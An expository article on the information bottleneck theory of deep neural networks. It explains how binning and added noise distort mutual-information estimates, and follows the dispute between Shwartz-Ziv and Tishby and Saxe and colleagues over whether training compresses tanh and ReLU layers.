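If the activations are spread smoothly, halving the bin width adds about one bit to the measured information for each direction in which they vary continuously. The number of these directions, called the effective dimension, may be smaller than the number of units. A ten-unit layer that receives its inputs from a three-unit layer gains about 3 bits per halving, not 10. In a finite dataset of N inputs, the growth slows as inputs get bins of their own and stops at log₂ N bits. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* plots the binned information in the 12-bit task for several bin widths, and the curves approach a constant 12 bits as the bins shrink.

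Wide bins can also limit the measured information. Two tanh units with 30 bins each have 900 possible patterns, so their binned information cannot exceed 9.8 bits, even if all 4,096 inputs produce different activations. With 60 bins per unit, the limit is 11.8 bits.

Geiger illustrates the effect of bin width with 512 inputs from four equally common classes, which a two-unit layer arranges in four separate clusters. If each cluster fits into its own bin, the measured I(X;T) is 2 bits, exactly enough to identify the class. Bins much larger than the whole arrangement give almost zero, and very small bins give close to log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Enlarging the bins by some factor has the same effect as shrinking all the activations by that factor. A fall in the binned value can therefore mean either that the clusters have tightened or that the layer's activations have become smaller.

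The position of the bins also matters. Tanh has a fixed range, so an analyst can choose evenly spaced bins in advance, but ReLU has no upper limit. Saxe and colleagues trained their ReLU networks first, then spaced 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations observed. For tanh, they also tried spacing the bins evenly over the weighted sum entering the unit instead of over its output. This puts many narrow bins near −1 and 1, where tanh is almost flat. With these bins, most layers of the same network no longer showed the fall in information that 30 equal bins had produced.

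### What analysis noise changes

The other remedy is to add random noise Z to the recorded activations and calculate I(X;T+Z). *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that such studies add noise or round the values only to measure the information, and leave the network itself unchanged.

The simplest case is a single linear unit, T = wX, whose input X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Z be independent normal noise with standard deviation s. A normal variable with variance v has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v). T + Z has variance w² + s², and once the input is known, only the noise is left, with variance s². Subtracting the two entropies gives

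I(X;T+Z) = ½ log₂(2πe(w² + s²)) − ½ log₂(2πe s²) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/s²)

With w = 1, this is 3.3 bits for s = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for s = 0.01, even though the unit is the same. The value grows without limit as s approaches zero. Once s is small, each halving of it adds about 1 bit, just as halving the bin width does. Bins of width 4.1s then give almost the same result as noise with standard deviation s, so one can think of binning as implicit noise.

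Binning and added noise can give different results. If a layer contains two identical copies of the unit, the second adds nothing to the binned information, because the first already determines its bin. With independent noise in each copy, the second does add information, because averaging the two gives a more precise reading of X. At w = 1 and s = 0.1, the information rises from 3.3 to 3.8 bits.

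Like binning, analysis noise can make information seem to grow with depth. Suppose the analyst measures 3.3 bits at one layer, and the next layer multiplies the activation X by 10. The analyst then adds new noise with s = 0.1 to the clean value 10X and measures 6.6 bits. Saxe and colleagues explain that the data processing inequality would apply only if the noise in the first layer passed through the network to the second. The multiplication would then enlarge that noise along with the signal.

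### The same function with different information

The measured information can also differ between two networks that compute the same function. If the next layer multiplies T by a weight v, the output is vwX. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 doesn't change the output, but with s = 0.1 it raises the measured information from 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

| First weight w | Next weight v | Analysis noise s | Output | I(X;T+Z) |
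|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | X | 3.3 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | X | 6.6 bits |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | X | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | X | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | X | 3.3 bits |

Saxe and colleagues describe the whole family of such networks, formed by dividing the first weight by any non-zero number c and multiplying the second by c. (They print the formula without the factor ½, which doubles each value but does not affect the argument.) These networks all make identical predictions on any data, so they generalize equally well, but their measured information can take any value above zero. The exact mutual information is invariant under such rescaling, but the value measured with added noise or bins is not.

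The problem also arises in ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten, and the next layer can cancel this exactly by dividing its weights on that output by ten. In a tanh network the cancellation is not exact, because larger weights move the unit to a different part of the tanh curve.

Amjad and Geiger recommend adapting the bins or the noise to the layer's own activations, to rule out changes that come from scaling alone. If s is a tenth of the standard deviation of T, the mutual information for the linear unit is 3.3 bits for every nonzero w. But ReLU units can be rescaled one at a time, so a single noise level for the whole layer does not fully solve the problem. Giving each unit its own noise level does, but then a unit that barely varies is measured with the same relative precision as one that varies a great deal, so the choice of noise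 still affects what is measured.

### The kernel density bound

For a whole layer and a real dataset, I(X;T+Z) has no simple formula. If the N inputs are equally likely and produce activation vectors t₁ to t_N, then T + Z is a mixture of N normal distributions, one centred on each vector. One can approximate the entropy of such a mixture by drawing many random samples from it, but this is slow, especially if the calculation has to be repeated throughout training. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, found bounds that require only the distances between pairs of centres. For independent noise with the same standard deviation s in every unit, the upper bound is

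I(X;T+Z) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2s²) ]

‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two activation vectors. Dividing its square by 2s² gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two normal distributions centred on them. The exponential turns this into a similarity, which is 1 if the vectors coincide and close to 0 if they are many noise widths apart. The inner average over j is roughly the share of the dataset that the noise makes indistinguishable from input i. Taking −log₂ of this share gives the number of bits needed to pick out that group, and the outer average takes the mean of this number over all inputs.

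The entropy of the mixture is hard to calculate because it contains the average of the logarithm of a sum. Kolchinsky and Tracey bound it by replacing each term of the sum with the exponential of its average logarithm. This can only lower the average, and the entropy is minus that average, so the result is an upper bound. The noise entropy h(Z) in this bound cancels when one subtracts h(Z) to get the information.

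If all the activation vectors coincide, every similarity is 1, every share is 1, and the bound is zero. If they are far apart, the only similarity left in each inner sum is that of the input with itself. Each share is then 1/N, and the bound becomes

−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂(1/N) = log₂ N

With 10,000 test images, the bound is again 13.3 bits, which is uninformative. If the activations form k tight clusters of equal size, far from one another, the bound is log₂ k.

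Replacing 2s² with 8s² in the formula gives a lower bound. For two inputs two noise widths apart, the lower bound is 0.32 bits and the upper bound is 0.82 bits, while the true value is about 0.49 bits. At ten noise widths, both bounds are within 0.00001 bits of 1 bit. Kolchinsky and Tracey found the same pattern in simulations with 100 normal distributions in ten dimensions. The bounds were tight when the centres were very close together or very far apart, and looser in between.

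The name "kernel density bound" comes from an older method that estimates a distribution by placing a smooth bump, or kernel, on each data point. For Gaussian bumps of equal width, the older entropy estimate differs from the upper bound only by a constant that depends on the number of dimensions. The bump width in the older method helps estimate an unknown distribution, whereas here it represents the assumed noise and is therefore part of the definition of the quantity being estimated.

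Squared distances add up across units, so the same noise hides less of the difference between two inputs in a wide layer. Saxe and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.1. If two inputs differ by 0.1 in each of 20 units, their similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the noise partly hides the difference. If they differ by 0.1 in each of 1,024 units, their similarity is about e⁻⁵¹, or practically zero. The mutual information estimate for the wide layer will therefore tend to be near log₂ N, even if no single unit separates the inputs well.

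A tighter bound would improve the calculation for a given s, but would not help the analyst choose s. If all the activations are distinct, changing s alone can bring the true I(X;T+Z) arbitrarily close to zero or to log₂ N. Saxe and colleagues make the same point with linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly once they had assumed a noise level.

### Can a fixed resolution be justified?

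One defence of binning is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so activations are never continuous. But single precision allows roughly 2³² different values per unit, while these studies use 30 to 100 bins. Saxe and colleagues repeated the 12-bit task with bins at full machine precision, and the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits. It fell only in the highest and smallest layers, near the end of training, when the tanh units were so saturated that different activations were stored as the same number. Limited precision therefore justifies only bins as fine as that precision. To justify 30 bins, one would have to round each activation to its bin before passing it on, and show that the network still performs as well. If the network rounds its activations this way in use, the bins are part of the network and no longer arbitrary.

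Robustness is a better argument. If small disturbances to a layer do not affect the output, details smaller than those disturbances may not matter, and it's reasonable to leave them out. The noise level should then depend on how much noise in the layer changes the output. In the table, noise of 0.1 in the original network changes the output by about 0.1. After the rescaling, the next weight is only 0.1, so noise of 1 is needed to change the output by the same amount, and with s = 1 the information is again 3.3 bits. Choosing the noise by its effect on the output therefore removes the rescaling problem, at least in this simple case. In a deep nonlinear network, this effect can differ between layers and between directions within a layer, and can change during training. Anyone who uses one noise level throughout would have to show that it suits every layer, direction and stage of training. Saxe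 and colleagues add that it is unclear whether robustness to this sort of noise influences generalization.

The remaining defence is to treat the result as a measure of how complex the layer's arrangement of inputs is, rather than of the information in T. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* describes the information with noise as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that are still distinguishable. This can be more useful than the exact value. Amjad and Geiger give an example with four equally common groups of inputs, two for each label. One network puts both groups with the first label below 0.5 and both groups with the second above it. Another puts one group of each label on each side of 0.5. Both networks' outputs fully determine the label, so the exact I(T;Y) is 1 bit for both. After binning at 0.5, it is still 1 bit for the first network but zero for the second,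 which is useful because a simple threshold can separate the labels only in the first.

They conclude that an analyst should choose bins to capture properties that matter for classification, not only to approximate the true information. A measure of complexity would still have to show the same trend over a reasonable range of bin widths or noise levels and predict something that simpler measures do not. In the linear example, the measure fails the second test because it rises from 3.3 to 6.6 bits only as a result of a tenfold increase in the standard deviation of T.

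## What did the information bottleneck theory claim about training?

The information bottleneck began as a way of summarizing data, with no connection to neural networks. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to shorten the description of a signal without losing what matters in it. Rate–distortion theory, the existing theory of lossy compression, requires someone to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is. This is very hard for speech, because nobody knows exactly which features of the sound a listener uses. Tishby and colleagues instead defined the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second variable, Y. In a speech recording, this is whatever helps to predict the words if Y is the transcript, but other features become relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

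### The trade-off

The method looks for a summary T of the input X that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The summary T should contain little information about the input X, measured by I(X;T), and much about the label Y, measured by I(T;Y). The analyst chooses β, the number of extra bits about the input that are acceptable in exchange for one more bit about the label. At β = 0, information about the label doesn't count, so the best summary gives every input the same value. As β grows, the summary keeps finer details that are relevant to the label.

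Suppose four inputs, A to D, are equally likely, and the label is positive with probability 0, ¼, ¾ and 1 respectively.

| Summary | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs together | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A with B, and C with D | 1 bit | 0.46 bits |
| All four separate | 2 bits | 0.59 bits |

The first bit about the input adds 0.46 bits about the label, but the second adds only 0.14. Of these three summaries, the pairs are therefore best when β is between about 2.2 and 7.3. Merging everything is best below that range, and keeping all four inputs apart is best above it. The method also allows random assignments, such as putting B in one group 80% of the time and in another 20%, so many intermediate summaries are possible.

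The information bottleneck bound is the largest I(T;Y) that any summary T can achieve for each value of I(X;T). Plotted against I(X;T), it is a rising curve that flattens out, with a slope of 1/β at each point. The curve depends only on the joint probabilities of X and Y, so it is the same for every network that learns a given task. Calculating it requires knowing those probabilities.

Tishby and colleagues showed that an optimal summary must satisfy

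p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities for input x and those for the summary value t, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each input goes mostly to values of T that predict the same labels as the input, and a larger β makes this matching stricter. The equation is circular because p(t) and p(y|t) depend on the assignment p(t|x). It can be solved by starting from a guess and recalculating each distribution in turn, but this may find only a local optimum.

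### Layers as points on a plane

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks. Each layer summarizes the input, so it has a position on the information plane that one can compare with the bound. This comparison would evaluate the hidden layers (those between the input and the output) as well as the output, whereas prediction error measures only the output. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that layers should come as close to the bound as possible, and that compression is necessary for generalization (good performance on new examples) because a finite sample is not enough to learn a very detailed representation reliably.

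The path of layers in their diagram was hypothetical, and they did not measure a network. They also saw no reason why existing training algorithms would reach the best point, and wanted new ones that would. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that ordinary training did bring the layers close to the bound.

### The 12-bit experiment

In the 12-bit task of *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, the 12 binary digits of each input stand for points spread evenly over a sphere. The label depends only on properties that do not change when the sphere is rotated or reflected. This divides the 4,096 possible inputs into 64 families, and the members of each family have the same label probabilities. Identifying the family takes at most 6 bits, so at least half of the input's 12 bits of information is irrelevant to the label.

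The label is slightly random. A steep S-shaped function converts each pattern's score into the probability of a positive label. Its threshold is set so that the two labels are about equally common. The mutual information between pattern and label, I(X;Y), is about 0.99 bits.

Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, contains a revised version of the 2017 paper. The largest network it describes has seven hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) gives the layer sizes of the network in the main figure as 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, counting the input and output. The hidden units used tanh, and the output unit used a similar S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks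 with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples to reduce the error. They added no penalty favoring simpler representations.

They trained 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and random selection of training patterns. At many points in training, they sorted each unit's activation into one of 30 equal bins and calculated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every layer. The calculations used all 4,096 patterns, including those the network had not trained on, so memorizing the training set alone could not produce a high I(T;Y).

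With 85% of the patterns in the training set, the networks went through two phases. At the start, the random weights destroyed much of the label information before it reached the later layers. During the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(T;Y) rose in every layer, and so did I(X;T), as Alomrani describes the plots. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of the remaining training, while I(T;Y) continued to increase, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase. Their snapshots show the networks at the start, after 400 epochs and after 9,000, so fitting took only about a twentieth of the training time.

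The layers nearest the output compressed first and fastest. The earliest layers changed little, since even random weights preserve most of the information in them. The 50 networks followed similar paths and finished near one another, although their individual weights were almost entirely different.

The size of the training set made a large difference. With only 5% of the patterns, or about 205, the fitting phase looked much the same, but I(T;Y) then fell sharply along with I(X;T), so the networks were discarding information they needed. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* attributes this overfitting mainly to the compression phase and suggests stopping training early to avoid it. A falling I(X;T) is therefore not in itself a sign of good generalization. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared networks fully trained on 3% to 85% of the patterns and found that the middle layers kept more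 information about the input when the training set was larger. They attributed this to larger training sets making more details of the input relevant.

In September 2017, Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* brought the results to a wider public and presented the information bottleneck as helping to explain why deep learning works so well.

### Four separate claims

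Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made four claims that do not depend on one another:

- Training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase.
- The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.
- Compression accounts for the good generalization of deep networks.
- The layers of a trained network lie close to the information bottleneck bound.

Layers might compress for reasons unrelated to random batches, and the compression that random batches cause might not improve generalization. A layer could also end up near the bound without a separate compression phase. Saxe and colleagues later argued that none of the claims about phases, randomness and generalization holds in general.

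For a lecture in November 2017, Tishby (2017) announced a proof that compressing the input matters far more for generalization than the dimension of the hypothesis class, the usual measure of how many different functions a model could learn.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the claim about the bound separately. For each trained layer, they put the label probabilities p(y|t) of its binned patterns into the equation for an optimal summary, then found the β at which the optimal assignment was closest to the layer's own. The five layers they plotted lay close to the bound, and the best β decreased with depth, as it should if later layers form coarser summaries.

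However, a layer's position on the plane is weak evidence in this task, because the labels are nearly certain. If T is the more likely label for each input, I(X;T) is at most 1 bit and I(T;Y) is about 0.95 bits or more, out of a possible 0.99, so the bound is almost flat beyond 1 bit. A layer that copied the whole input would have an I(T;Y) of 0.99 bits, and so no vertical gap from the bound. Comparing the assignments is a stricter test, but the match can only be approximate, because a binned layer always sends a given input to the same pattern, while the optimal summary at a finite β generally spreads it over several. Tishby and Zaslavsky had noted that getting closer to the bound requires random mappings between layers.

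### From noisy gradients to lost information

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's proposed explanation for compression starts with the gradient, which describes how much, and in which direction, the error changes when the weights change. Each batch contains different examples, so the gradient varies slightly from batch to batch. For every layer, they calculated the average gradient over the batches and the standard deviation between batches. They combined the values for all the weights in the layer, then divided the average by the standard deviation to get a signal-to-noise ratio.

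At first, the average gradient across batches was much larger than the standard deviation, so the batches mostly pushed the weights in the same direction. This was called the drift phase. After about 350 epochs, the ratio of the average to the standard deviation fell steeply, and the standard deviation became much larger than the average. This was called the diffusion phase. Such a change is normal once the training error is small, because the gradients from different batches then have little in common.

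Suppose the gradient for one weight averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 updates, the average gradient moves the weight 100 steps, while the random variation moves it about 1 step, because random movement grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the average drops to 0.001 and the standard deviation stays the same, the weight's movement over 100 updates becomes mostly random, with still about 1 step from the variation but only 0.1 steps from the average.

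The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. The random movements spread the weights out, but the training error limits them, because any movement that raises the error produces a gradient that pushes the weights back.
2. Over time, the weights approach the most random distribution that is compatible with a low training error. In the language of statistical physics, their entropy is as large as this constraint allows.
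3. This maximizes H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input.
4. H(X) is fixed at 12 bits and I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), so I(X;T) falls.

The third step does not follow from the second. The entropy of the weights describes how much they could vary from one network to another, whereas H(X|T) depends on how many inputs share the same activations within a single network. In a tanh network, H(X|T) is almost always zero however random the weights are, because different inputs produce different activations. Alomrani objects that the 2017 paper did not derive this part of the argument or explain how a network can add noise to its weights and still generalize.

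*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* includes a fuller version, from a 2019 manuscript that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote with Amichai Painsky. They split the weights of a unit into w*, their values at the end of the drift phase, and δ, the random movement since then. Before its activation function, the unit then receives

w*·T + δ·T

where T is the activation vector of the layer before. They treat w*·T as the signal and δ·T as noise. In a very wide layer, under certain assumptions, both sums are close to normally distributed and independent of each other. If the signal has strength A in some direction and the noise has strength λ, the information that passes through in that direction is at most

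½ log₂(1 + A/λ)

With A = 1, this limit falls from 1.7 bits to 0.07 bits as λ grows from 0.1 to 10. They argue that the noise builds up mainly in directions that do not affect the error, so the network loses irrelevant details and keeps what it needs to predict the label.

This would answer Alomrani's question about generalization, but δ·T is noise only to someone who does not know δ. In any one trained network, δ and w* are fixed, so both sums are exact functions of T. The limit would apply to the information between layers only if δ·T were random even when T is known. It would be random if the network drew a new δ for each input, but a deterministic network does not do this.

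The experimental support for the mechanism comes mostly from timing. Shwartz-Ziv and his co-authors varied the batch size and recorded when I(X;T) began to fall and when the signal-to-noise ratio dropped fastest. The two times shifted together, both in the 12-bit task and in a tanh network trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. But both could follow from the training error levelling off. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression with gradients from the full training set, which have no differences between batches. For ResNet-32, a much larger ReLU network trained on small color photographs, the 2019 manuscript reports that the signal-to-noise ratio and the theoretical limit both fell. It does not report a measurement of I(X;T), because the network was too large.

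The diffusion argument also implies that training should be faster by a factor of at least K² if each of K hidden layers has to do only part of the compression. In the 12-bit task, deeper networks reached 98% accuracy in fewer epochs. In the thesis, the fitted exponent for this speed-up is about 1.8, slightly below the predicted minimum of 2. Deeper networks might train faster for other reasons, so the result is weak evidence for diffusion in particular.

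### Why they binned the activations

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby justified calculating mutual information directly on the grounds that they knew the probability of every input and label in their task. Once the activations were discrete, they could work out the distributions p(t|x) and p(y|t) by counting. Because tanh is bounded, they could use the same 30 intervals for every layer and epoch. According to Alomrani, they adopted equally likely inputs and bins to avoid the infinite or constant mutual information that a deterministic network otherwise produces. None of these is a reason to use 30 bins rather than 10 or 1,000.

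The 2019 manuscript added the argument that computers have finite precision, but this justifies only much finer bins than these. In reply to critics, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* instead defends binning mainly for saturating activation functions such as tanh. It says that for functions without an upper limit, such as ReLU, the analyst must adapt the bins or noise to each layer as training proceeds, and it criticizes Saxe and colleagues for using a single range throughout.

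## Why did tanh networks seem to compress and ReLU networks not?

Saxe and colleagues repeated the 12-bit experiment with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code and saw the same rise and fall in information about the input. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and used 100 equal bins that covered the full range of activations across all layers and epochs. The measured information rose in every ReLU layer and did not fall. Both networks did well on test data, so the ReLU network had learned the task without a compression phase, at least by this measure.

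Small samples can't explain the difference, because both measurements cover all 4,096 inputs. That leaves the network itself and the choice of bins, which determines what quantity is being measured.

To check that the result did not depend on a tiny network or on binning, Saxe and colleagues trained larger networks on the MNIST digits, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. They estimated mutual information with the kernel density bound on the 10,000 test images. The tanh network compressed again, but the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer, whose units saturate. They kept three of the hidden layers narrow because the estimate is more accurate in few dimensions. Because the calculation was slow, they trained each network only once, so they could not tell how much the result varies with the starting weights.

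They also tried two other activation functions on the 12-bit task, averaging over 50 runs. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), flattens at both ends like tanh, but more gradually, and it gave modest compression. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU and gave no compression. A third estimator, which calculates entropy from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors, also showed compression in several tanh layers and none in the ReLU layers. Compression seemed to occur in networks whose activation function flattens at both ends.

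### A model with one hidden unit

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference using a three-neuron network with an input, a hidden unit and an output. The input X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden unit multiplies X by a weight w and applies tanh, and the analyst sorts the result into 30 bins of equal width between −1 and 1. The mutual information between X and the binned activation is the entropy of the binned activation.

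The probability of a bin is the chance that the input falls between the two values that produce the bin's edges. The top bin runs from 14/15 to 1, and tanh reaches 14/15 when its argument is 1.684. With w = 1, an input lands in the top bin if it is above 1.684, which happens 4.6% of the time. With w = 10, it must be above 0.168, which happens 43% of the time. With w = 0.1, it must be above 16.8, which practically never happens.

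Doing this for every bin gives the values below. The last column gives the results of the same calculation for a ReLU unit, with bins of the same width (1/15) extended upward as far as needed.

| Weight w | Inputs in the two outermost tanh bins | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 bits | 1.14 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits | 5.11 bits |
| 100 | 98.7% | 1.15 bits | 6.80 bits |
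| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.02 bits | 8.46 bits |

When w is small, the tanh activations cluster around zero and occupy only a few bins. Near w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30, and the measured information comes close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. As w grows further, more inputs fall in the two outermost bins, until the binned activation gives little more than the sign of the input, which is 1 bit of information. A unit whose weight grew during training would therefore show a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, even though tanh still gives every input its own activation and so discards nothing.

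With ReLU, half of the inputs always land in the lowest bin. The other half spread over more bins as w grows, and each tenfold increase in w eventually adds about 1.66 bits. This rise is no more a sign of learning than the fall with tanh is, because the next layer can cancel the larger weight exactly. The model therefore explains both the compression in the tanh network and the steady increase in the ReLU network without any learning, which weakens both as evidence.

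This explanation applies to real training only if the weights grow, and Saxe and colleagues argue that in a tanh network they practically have to. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network that starts with small weights can compute only linear functions until some of its units reach the curved part. The weights grew in all the networks they trained. In the tanh network, the activations of the last three layers became concentrated in the top and bottom bins.

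Saturation could also explain why training slows during the compression phase, a slowdown that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed to diffusion. Where tanh is flat, changing the weights hardly changes the output, so the gradients are small.

The result that Saxe and colleagues got with bins spaced evenly over the unit's weighted sum fits this account. In the model, this amounts to binning wX before applying tanh, and the information then keeps rising with w, even though the unit is the same.

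### Linear networks with exact information

A layer might compress in ways that can't be seen in a single unit. For example, two units could become nearly identical, or the whole layer could stop responding to some combination of inputs. Saxe and colleagues looked for such effects in linear networks, whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged and so can't saturate.

They used a "teacher" network to generate the data, by multiplying 100 random inputs by fixed weights and adding noise to the result. A "student" network with 100 hidden units then learned to predict the teacher's output from 100 examples. The inputs were independent normal variables, each with variance 1/N, where N = 100. If W̄ is the matrix that turns the inputs into the hidden activations, and one adds analysis noise Z with variance σ² to each unit, the information is exactly

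I(X;T+Z) = ½ log₂ det(E + W̄W̄ᵀ / Nσ²)

where E is the identity matrix. The determinant multiplies the contributions of independent directions, so the formula can also be written as a sum with one term per direction:

I(X;T+Z) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + sₖ² / Nσ²)

Here sₖ is the factor by which the layer stretches the input in direction k. (Besides the ½, the printed formula lacks the N, which is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 0.01 instead of the stated 1.)

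The student predicted new examples reasonably well, but the measured information did not fall during training, so there was no sign of a further mechanism that compresses. However, the estimator is biased toward this outcome. If the layer stretched all 100 directions by a factor of 1, the measured information would be 0.7 bits, and if it stretched them by 10, it would be 50 bits. When the noise is held fixed, a network that starts from small weights can show compression only if the directions it shrinks outweigh the ones it amplifies. Saxe and colleagues also mention that their inputs had no special directions. They did not study the case, possible in real data, where the inputs that vary most are also the most relevant.

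They used the same kind of network to test whether compression accounts for good generalization. A second linear student, trained in batches of five examples, overfitted badly, and its information about the input did not fall either. The two students looked alike on the horizontal axis of the information plane but generalized differently. It's not clear why, because the paper gives the same numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples for both. Conversely, a tanh network trained on only 30% of the 12-bit patterns still compressed but overfitted modestly. These results are counterexamples to a general rule that compression accounts for good generalization, but they don't rule out a weaker statistical connection.

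Saxe and colleagues did not test the claim that trained layers lie close to the information bottleneck bound. They note that the bound is known for linear networks with normally distributed inputs, so they could have tested the claim on those networks.

### Training without randomness

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that random differences between batches cause compression. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training tanh and ReLU networks with both stochastic gradient descent, using one random example per update, and full-batch gradient descent. The full-batch method computes each update from the entire training set, so nothing is random after the starting weights are set.

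The tanh network compressed strongly under both methods, and the ReLU network under neither. The compression seen in the 12-bit task therefore doesn't require randomness. This is stronger evidence than the timing that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby relied on, because compression still occurred without its supposed cause. Randomness could still contribute in some cases, and Saxe and colleagues limit their conclusion to the cases they investigated.

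They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients. It dropped sharply during training in every network, including the ReLU network on MNIST and the linear networks, whose hidden layers did not compress. So a shift from drift to diffusion can happen without compression.

### Thirty relevant inputs and seventy irrelevant ones

These results may seem to conflict with common sense, because a network that generalizes well has to ignore inputs that are pure noise, and ignoring them is a kind of compression. Saxe and colleagues therefore gave a linear student 100 inputs and set the teacher's weights on 70 of them to zero, so that only the other 30 affected the teacher's output.

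The information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly. The information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the relevant ones. So the network did discard irrelevant details, but I(X;T+Z) for the whole input did not fall, because the gain in relevant information was larger than the loss of irrelevant information.

This test is perhaps the most useful for the theory, because it separates two claims that the information plane does not distinguish. The results support the claim that learning removes irrelevant information, but not the claim that compression happens in a separate phase after fitting. They also show that a rising I(X;T+Z) is poor evidence that nothing was compressed, including in Saxe and colleagues' own ReLU results.

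### The reply on OpenReview

The argument began before the paper was published, when Saxe and colleagues submitted it to ICLR, which conducts its reviews in public on OpenReview. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) describe the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", in which they wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network that did go through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then ran the experiments with the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimators, and again found no compression in the ReLU layers.

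The accusation of an estimation error does not hold for the binned 12-bit results, because both sides computed the information in their binned activations exactly. If the target is instead the exact I(X;T), both sides got it wrong. The counterexample is a better argument, because one ReLU network with two phases refutes the claim that ReLU networks never compress, provided one accepts how the compression was measured. It can't restore the claim that compression is general, which a single ReLU network that doesn't compress would refute.

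The published versions of the critique differ somewhat on this point. In the 2018 abstract, Saxe and colleagues write that the path on the information plane depends mainly on the activation function. In the 2019 abstract, they add that this holds when one computes the information "using simple binning", and that the original claims reflect the assumptions needed to get a finite value. They write in both abstracts that functions like ReLU do not compress, but in the 2019 discussion they write only that these functions do not always compress.

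*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* later used a study by a University of Bristol group to object to a fixed noise level and a single range of bins.

### Bins that follow the activations

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. Suppose the largest activation anywhere in training is 100, and the range is divided into 100 bins of width 1. If a layer's activations are all below 1, they all fall in the first bin, and the measured information is zero even if the layer gives all 4,096 inputs different activations. If another layer reached 1,000 near the end of training, the bins would be ten times wider, which could change the measured values for every layer at every earlier epoch.

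Their alternative sets new bin boundaries for each layer at each epoch so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. They also adapted the kernel density method by scaling the noise to the layer's largest activation. They tested networks with five hidden layers on the same 12-bit task, using 50 sets of random starting weights per activation function. The ReLU networks' behavior varied. In some, two hidden layers compressed at the start of training and fitting came afterwards. Others only fitted, and in others the information about the input hardly changed. Averaging over the 50 networks mostly cancelled the rises and falls.

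An average curve that stays flat can therefore hide networks that do compress, and a single run may not be typical. Both problems matter for the earlier experiments, which relied on averages for the 12-bit task and on single runs for MNIST.

Chelombiev and colleagues also tested six other functions that have no upper limit. Three of them (ELU, Swish and centered softplus) showed compression on average, though less than tanh did. The researchers conclude that compression does not require saturation. This is correct if saturation means flattening at both ends, but all three functions flatten out for large negative inputs, so the result does not exclude a role for saturation at one end. Softplus flattens in the same way but showed a different amount of compression from centered softplus, which is the same function minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every activation shifts the adaptive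 bins by the same amount, so the difference must come from how the networks trained. This is some of the clearest evidence in the dispute of an effect that the bins did not create.

Adding L2 regularization, a penalty on the squares of the weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training and drew all the layers toward the same value of I(X;Bin(T)). Shrinkage of the whole layer can't explain this, because the bins were adaptive and followed the layer's overall scale. With fixed bins, smaller weights would automatically lower the measured information. Some units shrinking more than others could still explain the result. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* cites a similar finding by Elad and colleagues, who used a different estimator on MNIST. Their ReLU network compressed when they penalized large weights, but not in ordinary training.

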